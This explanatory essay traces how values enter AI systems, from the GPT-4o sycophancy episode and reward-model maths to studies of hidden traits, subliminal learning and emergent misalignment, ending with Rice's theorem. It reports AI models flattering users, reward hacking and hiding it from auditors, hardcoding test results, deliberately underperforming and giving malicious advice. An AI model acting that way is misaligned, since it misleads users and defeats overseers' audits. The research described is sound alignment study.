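OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the written instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), acknowledged that, besides flattering people, the model had confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

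Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the pursuit of human approval, in which a model adapts its answers to the quirks of the people judging them instead of improving the answers. The brief was prompted by a *New York Times* article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it on examples of good answers written by people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The last main stage is usually preference training, in which the model learns from judgements about which answers are better.

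In the standard version, raters compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Suppose a user writes that she is about to leave her job to sell candles and asks whether this is a good idea. Answer A is that the plan is brave and brilliant, and answer B is a question about how many candles she has sold so far.

The developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score, $r$, that fits the raters' choices. The usual assumption, which comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

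$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is the curve that CNAF used for its risk scores, applied to the gap between two answers' scores instead of a household's raw score.

If seven raters out of ten prefer the flattering answer, the formula has to give 0.7, and rearranging it gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Training finds this gap through small adjustments. Each vote for A raises the gap in proportion to the probability the model currently gives to B, and each vote for B lowers it in proportion to the probability of A. When the model's probability for A reaches 0.7, the seven votes for A raise the gap by 7 × 0.3 and the three votes for B lower it by 3 × 0.7. Both come to 2.1, so the gap stays the same.

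The three people who wanted the candle-seller to hear a hard question made the gap smaller, but the reward model contains no separate record of them. The gap would also be 0.85 if every rater chose flattery seven times in ten, or if 40% of raters always chose flattery and the other 60% tossed a coin. Someone who had the reward model and all its parameters couldn't tell whether the raters disagreed with each other or were individually undecided.

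Next, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ before this stage, $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favours high-reward answers. Suppose the candle-seller was equally likely to get either answer before this stage. With $\beta$ at 1, she now gets the flattering one 70% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred it. With $\beta$ at 3, the odds are $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or about 12.7 to 1, and she gets it 93% of the time.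 The developers' choice of $\beta$ therefore decided how close the model came to always giving the answer most raters preferred.

### How the thumbs tipped the balance

OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the company's written principles and liked by users. People set the numerical weight of each signal, as they do for X's ranking, and the company acknowledges that the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the model's behaviour.

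The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift larger. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

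Testing changes separately can miss a failure that appears only when they are made together. Suppose the combined reward for the frank answer to the candle-seller is 0.60 higher than for the flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.25. The frank answer still leads by 0.35 after any one change and by 0.10 after any two, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.15.

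Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights or explains how the company turned thumbs into a reward. A thumb rates a single answer instead of comparing two, and it comes only from users who bother to press it. It also comes early, when the candle-seller knows whether an answer pleases her but may need a year to find out whether it was good advice. The thumb is a proxy label for a good answer, and it leaves out whatever the user can't yet judge.

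Anyone who read the training code would presumably have found the new signal and its weight. They might well have approved, because counting users' opinions seems respectful. OpenAI still says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. To predict flattery, the reader would have needed to know how people rate a chatbot that praises them, and how strongly the main signal worked against flattery.

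### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old version. The users who had the update seemed to like it.

The comparison used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. These measures are similar to the signal OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Auditors of the hospital score would have had the same problem if they had checked it only against costs.

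Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no pre-release test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers had been told to focus on tone and style, while OpenAI says that some testers were more worried about those things. Managers had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good numbers, and they relied on the numbers, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

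Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with personality or honesty, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In training, it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with the candle-seller, who may be less satisfied in a year if she loses her savings. But training would still aim for satisfaction, and some good advice never satisfies the person who gets it.

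### Whose approval counts

People often say that preference training gives a model "human values". In the April update, the most obvious candidates for those humans are the users who pressed the rating buttons. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI conceded that one default personality can't suit them all. Users who never pressed a button had no direct influence on this signal, and ratings from people who disliked flattery were averaged with everyone else's, as with the three raters in the example.

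A company that pays raters gives them written instructions. If it tells them to prefer the answer that the user would find most encouraging, seven out of ten might choose the praise for the candle business. If it tells the same people to prefer what an experienced shopkeeper would say, perhaps only three would choose the praise, and the reward gap would change from 0.85 to −0.85, even though the raters' own values had stayed the same. A rater who follows instructions is reporting how well an answer meets somebody else's standard, much as a housing officer in Hillingdon can apply the ten-year rule without agreeing with it. Raters who disagree may hold different values or may only have read the instructions differently, and the comparisons alone aren't enough to tell which.

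Staff also decide how much each signal counts, and at OpenAI they decided to release the update despite testers' doubts. The company accepted that interpreting users' feedback was "ultimately our responsibility". Users' ratings favoured agreement, but employees determined how much those ratings influenced the model. Those employees didn't want a flattering chatbot. On the design-history account, flattery therefore wasn't a value of the update, even though the update reliably produced it, just as discrimination wasn't a value of Hillingdon's rule.

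### The stage at which values are set

Several recent experiments suggest that much of what a chatbot values is settled before preference training, even though the GPT-4o episode makes that training look like the source.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four small models through fine-tuning and preference training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions (such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They defined a model's "value" on a topic as its average mix of those three stances.

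Fine-tuning moved the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, and about 72% of the relevant answers in it were neutral. Training on WildChat raised one model's average probability of being neutral about immigration by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Another set, Alpaca, contains machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Both sets were made to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration. A developer who used WildChat would have copied the caution of another company's model without choosing to.

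Preference training on two popular sets of comparisons did much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the further changes minimal, which is a little strong, since on climate change the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with one training method and 0.27 with another. They say the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in such sets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style.

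To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides, and found that the same preferences can produce different values under different training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate reward model and penalises drift from the fine-tuned model, left stances on immigration almost unchanged, though a weaker penalty allowed more movement. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. When the preferred answers favoured immigration, as the fine-tuned model already tended to, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53. When they opposed it, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition.

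These results can be reconciled with the GPT-4o episode because flattery is largely a matter of tone, and the responses in ordinary comparisons do differ in tone. A model could learn from its users' ratings to call every business plan brilliant without changing its answers about immigration.

Christian and colleagues looked at an earlier stage. Developers normally make a reward model by retraining an existing language model to give scores. The researchers had ten leading reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same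 comparisons, and the top-scoring answers were still versions of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

The preference formula offers a way to trace this back. If training multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, one can also run the calculation in reverse and treat the difference between any two models as if a reward had produced it:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + \text{constant}$$

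An answer that the second model gives more often than the first gets a positive reward, up to the constant. The researchers used this method to compare Gemma and Llama models, giving more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use. In all 21 pairings, the imaginary reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". They also found this split in the probabilities of two models that had only been pretrained.

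More comparisons from raters can reduce the inherited difference. When the team trained its own reward models, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during training, and roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from both after that many. Another team's reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

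This result matters because a reward model's scores are supposed to represent the raters' values. Where the raters' comparisons give little guidance, the scores seem to reflect the text Meta or Google used in pretraining instead. However, one-word answers reveal little about anyone's values, and a preference for "love" over "freedom" may have little effect on advice about candles.

Research on commercial models supports this. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and fine-tuning. The versions behaved very similarly in tests of how often they gave unsafe answers, refused harmless requests or cheated at a programming task. The team was surprised, and warned against assuming that other companies' models would behave alike. The April update justifies that caution,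 since OpenAI traced a large change in behaviour to the reward signals.

Fine-tuning matters a great deal, but reading the fine-tuning examples may not reveal a model's values. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing the examples that display an unwanted behaviour often does surprisingly little to remove that behaviour from the model. A reader who found nothing objectionable in the examples could therefore be wrong about what the model would learn from them, as experiments with deliberately planted traits also suggest.

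### Documents that state the intended values

Some companies publish the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec, a long and frequently revised document, covers firm limits, such as not producing extremist content, and character traits, such as being "rationally optimistic". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them using a list of principles it calls a constitution, and says it also tries to give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

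Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation in September. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). According to Revell (*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), it runs to 37 pages and should guide development from 2027. THE Journal reported that the draft puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept being shut down (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training that autumn, so it described the company's hopes for its models rather than how its existing models behaved.

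These documents are much easier to read than parameters, and they can state priorities that a reader would struggle to infer from a model's answers. They are evidence of intended values in van de Poel's sense. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so a careful reader would have expected ChatGPT to tell the candle-seller the truth. For several days that expectation would have been wrong, and nothing in the document indicated that a new reward signal was encouraging flattery.

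The published standard was still useful because it let outsiders point out that the model was breaking OpenAI's own rules. Without it, OpenAI could have described the flattery as a warmer personality that some people disliked.

### Testing models against the documents

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, turned that complaint into a test. They split the published documents into statements, had a language model write 20 prompts for each, collected answers from 16 models and had language models judge whether each answer complied. Their minimum standard was that a company's model should satisfy the company's document when the company's own model is the judge.

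| Company | Document | Statements | Answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Constitution of 2023 | 49 | 82% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec | 46 | 76% |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a chatbot of 2022 | 23 | 64% |

Averaging over judges from all three companies made little difference to the scores, so there was little sign that models were lenient towards their own answers. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to choose them, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The companies also set themselves different tasks, and Google's score measures later models against rules written for an older one. All the models tested have since been replaced.

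A model's high score for complying with a document doesn't prove that the document shaped it. Overall, Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec better than OpenAI's own models did, although Anthropic presumably didn't train them on it. They did badly on one statement, that refusals should be about a sentence long and shouldn't preach. Claude's refusals were often long and included remarks that could sound judgemental, while GPT-4.1 apologised briefly and stopped. That statement is a choice about manners, and a model can break it without being less safe or honest.

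Almost every model scored poorly on a more serious statement, about preventing imminent harm. Under this statement, a model should try to prevent harm in a dangerous situation, but should also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When a prompt described an emergency, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for it. Ahmed and colleagues think the models responded correctly and the statement was badly worded, because CPR would prevent the harm.

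The judges filled the role of human raters and followed the statement as their instructions. If a company used such verdicts as a reward, training would push the model to stop explaining CPR, and its score for preventing harm would rise.

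## Language models trained to have a hidden trait

OpenAI noticed that GPT-4o was flattering people and then had to work out why. Other researchers deliberately train a model to have a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls or a secret loyalty to one country, and see whether anyone can find it. Because they know which trait they put in, they can check whether a guess is right, which nobody can do with guesses about CNAF's motives.

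### Four teams and a concealed objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test as a game. They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward signal in ways its makers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

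One method from that study works because a chatbot is still a program for continuing text, so an auditor can have it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide a trait when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user. Ordinary conversation isn't always enough to detect hidden behavior. In another game that year, auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify the ones that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

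People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden trait. Researchers have therefore built automated auditors, which are language models that question other models. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a paper from Anthropic, describes one that found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues set a harder test. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 traits, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained every version not to confess to its trait. The auditor, a small Claude model, could talk to each version and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

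| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many scraps of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies whose first words the auditor's tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

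Success also depended on how the model had acquired its trait. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the trait. They succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had the more thorough training against confessing it.

Anyone who read the training files could have identified the hidden trait, because the files contained either 3,000 conversations that displayed it or 40,000 documents that described it. The training program was ordinary and would not have revealed the trait. Sometimes the files left traces in the model that an auditor could find. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Conversation rarely exposed this, but when a tool made the model write user messages, it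 wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor guessed the trait from there.

These success rates may not carry over to commercial models. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a trait added by a short, narrow round of training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually in ordinary training. Anthropic has also tested the audit it carries out before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. But nobody had trained these three models to hide what they were doing.

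### Looking inside the model

Some of the auditors' tools examined the model's internal activity instead of its answers. As a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. No single number means much, but particular combinations often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as sarcasm or France. Researchers call such a combination a direction, because one can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

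To find these directions, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller program that learns to rebuild each list of activations, $h$, from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $a_i$ is how strongly it is present, which is zero for almost every direction. Training does not name the directions. To name one, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and summarises what they have in common. Researchers can then test whether the direction matters by steering the model, which means adding some of the direction to the activations, or taking some away, while the model writes.

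In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, the auditor identified a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to directions about AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the tools that needed no access to the model's internals succeeded in 15 runs, and autoencoders added little across the full set of models.

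The audits went wrong in several ways. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder picked out directions about the format of programming contests, a good clue, but the auditors kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and auditors wasted time following these up. The names given to directions can also mislead, because a name such as "deception", like the "spam" label in X's feed, is only as accurate as the examples it is based on.

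### A love of owls in a list of numbers

A trait is easy to find in training files that describe it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love an animal, such as the owl. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a fresh copy, the student, on thousands of these lists without showing it the instruction. After training, the student names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

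In the most favourable set-up, one of Nief and colleagues' models named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and 97.9% afterwards. The researchers found no effect with dolphins.

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer failed if teacher and student came from different base models, and they offered a mathematical reason. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then shift by a small amount $\delta$. For some input, which could be a list of numbers, let $g$ describe how the model's output responds to a small change in each parameter. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $g \cdot \delta$. If the student takes a small training step to close that gap, its parameters move by $\eta\,(g \cdot \delta)\,g$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The part of this movement that goes in the teacher's direction is proportional to

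$$\delta \cdot \eta\,(g \cdot \delta)\,g = \eta\,(g \cdot \delta)^2$$

Because a square can't be negative, a small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, and usually brings it closer. If the student starts from different parameters, its $g$ is different, so the product is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) train a network to recognize handwritten digits and give it spare outputs that have nothing to do with that task. They then train a second network, with the same starting parameters, to copy only the spare outputs on images of random noise. The second network is never trained on digits or labels, but afterwards it recognizes digits much better than chance. In their experiments, this worked only when the two networks started out identical.

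Language models don't strictly need to share a base model with their teacher to pick up its hidden trait, but the effect is much larger when they do. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on numbers generated by one another and compared them with control students, which had learned from a teacher without a favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35.3 percentage points in those students. When the two had different starting parameters and had read their training text in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a typical rise of 0.8 points.

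Studies also disagree about whether the effect depends on the method of training. Most of these experiments leave the model's original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, known as LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they retrained the whole model, and concluded that it was a by-product of the add-on. Tang and colleagues retrained a whole model and still found the effect.

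### What the numbers and the weights give away

A person who read the student's training data would see lists of numbers and could not tell from them that the teacher prefers dogs. With the right comparison, a statistician might notice that the teacher uses some numbers more often than it would without that preference. When Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one drawn at the teacher's frequencies, students in one family of models still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference. Students in another family acquired only 5 to 36%, so most of the signal in that family lay in the order of the numbers or their relation to the request.

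The model itself can better identify the instruction behind the numbers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reasoned that the instruction that produced the numbers should make them more probable than any other instruction would. They first replaced the instruction with a string of artificial "words", made of adjustable numbers, and searched for the string that made the data most probable. Then they asked the model to put that string into English, and kept the sentences that best predicted the data. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered instruction named the right animal. For the cat data, it described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, which was shown examples of the data and asked to propose instructions, never named the animal in 20 attempts.

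The method also recovered traits from data even when the student model trained on that data had not acquired them. An auditor who relied on it could correctly detect the teacher model's preference for cats but wrongly conclude that the student shared it.

For the student, one can look at the learned parameters. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, do this without running the student at all. They subtract the original model's parameters from the student's, which leaves only what training changed. For each candidate word $w$, they take the direction $\tau_w$ that stands for it inside the original model, and measure how much of the change lies along it:

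$$s(w) = \sum_m \left\lVert \tau_w^{\top}\, \Delta W_m \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W_m$ is the change to one block of parameters, and the sum covers all the blocks that write to the model's main stream of activations. The researchers tested 30 students, each with a favourite animal or colour, against 12,688 English words. The trait ranked first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of the misses were close, with "kitten" ahead of "cat" for the cat students and "turquoise" ahead of "teal" for one other student.

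This method came closer than any other in these experiments to reading a trait directly from a model's parameters, and it worked better than asking the student. When the researchers used both methods to rank the same 30 possible answers, they got the right one first for 25 students using the parameters, and for at most 17 using the probabilities of the student's own answers. But the method needs the original model for comparison, and it looks for traits that a word or short phrase can name. A preference for long-standing residents over newcomers might not show up as any single word.

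It is also doubtful that the students had acquired a preference. Amjith and colleagues told some teachers to love cats and others to hate them. Before training, the model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers. Students of the cat-loving teachers did so in 42%, and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%. Both groups had picked up the topic of cats but not their teachers' feelings about them. However, students of teachers that hated the colour crimson rarely named it as their favourite. The researchers add that the changed parameters do carry some trace of the teacher's attitude, but finding "cat" at the top of the list would not be enough to conclude that a student loves cats.

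### Flawed code and bad characters

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security holes, with no warning to the user. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The result surprised the researchers, who called it emergent misalignment.

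How often the effect appeared depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found the effect again, but only two of 12 open models, both very large, showed it consistently.

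The original study had two controls. Models trained on secure code did not become malicious, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Schreiber and Goldstein compared secure and insecure training by asking two versions of one model to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

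In the second control, the harmless set had the same answers as the harmful one, so a reader might have learned little from the answers alone. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared how the two sets would adjust a model's parameters and found that the adjustments were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. A security expert who read the harmful set would have spotted the holes in the code but, without having seen such an experiment before, would have had little reason to predict a change in the model's opinion of Nazis. The training program was the same for all the sets.

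In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation inside the model. The OpenAI team produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The team then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions to compare models before and after training. They picked the 1,000 directions whose activations had grown most and steered the model with each one.

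Ten directions strongly influenced misbehaviour. The most powerful, which the team named "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and removing it made the malicious models behave better. Several of the others related to sarcasm. The team suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. On this account, bad advice is more probable from a villain or a joker than from a helpful assistant, so training on bad advice strengthens those characters, along with the rest of their behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the source of these directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

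Giordani prefers a simpler account, in which the new training erodes the earlier safety training. In one test, the model trained on insecure code assigned a murderous sentence roughly the same probability as the version without safety training did, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower one. This account can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also used a GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became broadly malicious only after training on bad advice. Both accounts could be partly right, since a model might lose its habit of acting as a helpful assistant and fall back on characters it had already learned.

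The "toxic persona" direction gave the best result of any internal method here. Its growth separated every malicious model from every harmless one in the main set of experiments. It also increased when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still passed all the test questions. But Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it at will and had copies of the model from just before and just after a short round of training. Someone auditing a finished chatbot for an unknown fault may have none of these advantages.

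### Are these values or only answers?

Almost all these experiments detect a trait by asking the model questions and counting its answers. If a small change to the question changes the count, that is a reason to doubt that the model has a value at all.

There is good evidence for this doubt. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measures how often models go along with an answer that the prompt has endorsed. In a test in Twi, a language of Ghana, one model chose the endorsed answer 70.8% of the time, but only 4.2% of the time after a paraphrase. Nief and colleagues' student model, which had a preference for wolves, was just as sensitive to wording. It was trained with an opening line that introduced it as ChatGPT, and it named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same line. When the line correctly introduced it as Qwen, the figure was 0.9%.

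Other measurements are less sensitive to wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five language models each reword the questions. Models' self-reported values shifted moderately, but their decisions in scenarios where values conflicted hardly changed. An effect may also keep its direction when its size varies. In *AfriSyCo*, endorsing an answer made models more likely to choose it under all three main wordings, by between 20.1 and 42.5 percentage points.

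How much a model's answers change also depends on which part of the test is changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had a Llama model compare countries on several traits. 8.9% of the countries' rankings moved significantly when the question was reworded, and 35.6% did when the setting in which the model was supposedly working was changed. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the political neutrality of models' answers varied with the language of the prompt. This pattern stayed almost the same when the researchers changed the scoring method or the amount of randomness in the answers. A test in English alone would misdescribe a model that is reliably more partisan in one language than another.

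In the steering experiments, adjusting GPT-4o along one direction changed its replies to many unrelated questions. This suggests that the replies share an underlying cause, since the result would be odd if each were a separate habit. But the experiments don't show that the model considers anything good, because an actor who plays a villain also gives consistent answers. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory of learned characters does not predict how coherent such a character will be.

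A trait that depends on the setting is a practical problem for an auditor. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, re-examined the control in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching. Models trained on it had seemed harmless in 2025, but one of them gave malicious answers when the new test questions resembled the training requests. So did models that had passed the standard tests after training on a mixture of flawed and harmless examples. An auditor who had read the training data would have known which questions to try, though not that the models were malicious.

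## What can be inferred from code in general

An auditor who questions a chatbot can try only some of the things people might ask it. A program's complete code may reveal more, but no tool can report, for every program, whether that program ever does some forbidden thing. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of this in 1953.

### Why no checker works for every program

Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. One example is whether the program ever puts a household in Band D. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "Traveller", which a text search can check. A behavioural property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. Rice proved that, for every non-trivial behavioural property, no procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer for all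 programs.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

Now suppose somebody has a tool that can tell whether any program ever puts a household in Band D. Take a program Q that has nothing to do with housing and may or may not stop, and add Hillingdon's rule after it:

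```
run(Q)
if years_of_residence < 10:
    band = "D"
```

The combined program reaches the housing rule, and so puts households in Band D, only if Q stops. The tool would therefore show whether Q stops, for any Q, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property if the housing rule is replaced with a different ending.

People can still understand particular programs. Anyone can see what Hillingdon's two lines do on their own. A tool can also give correct answers for some programs and return "don't know" for the rest. If a program always finishes and accepts a finite number of inputs, a tester could in principle try them all, although the digit reader's $2^{256}$ possible images are far too many to test. Testing only some inputs can prove that a program can go wrong, but often can't prove that it never will.

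### Programs built for checking

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, want programmers to address this limit at the design stage by writing software whose important properties they can prove. An invariant is a fact about a program that holds for every input, for example that changing an applicant's nationality never changes the band. Programmers can divide the code into small modules, prove simple invariants for each, and combine these into a computer-checkable proof about the whole program. They can also add assertions, which stop the program when a stated condition fails. Assertions catch errors as they happen but don't guarantee that none will occur.

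As a warning, the paper cites a radiation machine that regulators approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle bug let it give unsafe doses, and three people died.

Kroll and colleagues also claim that observers can never be certain a program has a property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. This is too strong for short programs. Anyone can prove that Hillingdon's two lines ignore nationality, though nobody designed them for verification. The claim is much closer to true for X's public repository, which had grown to roughly 615,000 lines by the 2025 update.

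Kroll and colleagues also doubt that publishing code is always necessary. A government office could publish a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which hides the rule but lets others detect whether the office later swaps in another one. The office could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that the committed rule produced a certain decision, while keeping the rule secret. Published code alone doesn't give people this assurance, because the office might be running a different program. Such proofs would show only that the office applied the same rule to everyone, and Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistently applied rule can be a bad one.

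Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination. The health-care score supports her argument. Even if its makers had published a valid proof that it never used race, Black patients would still have had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The makers would have had to know already that patients with the same costs could differ in how sick they were to choose a more useful property to prove.

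### Three explanations of the same choice

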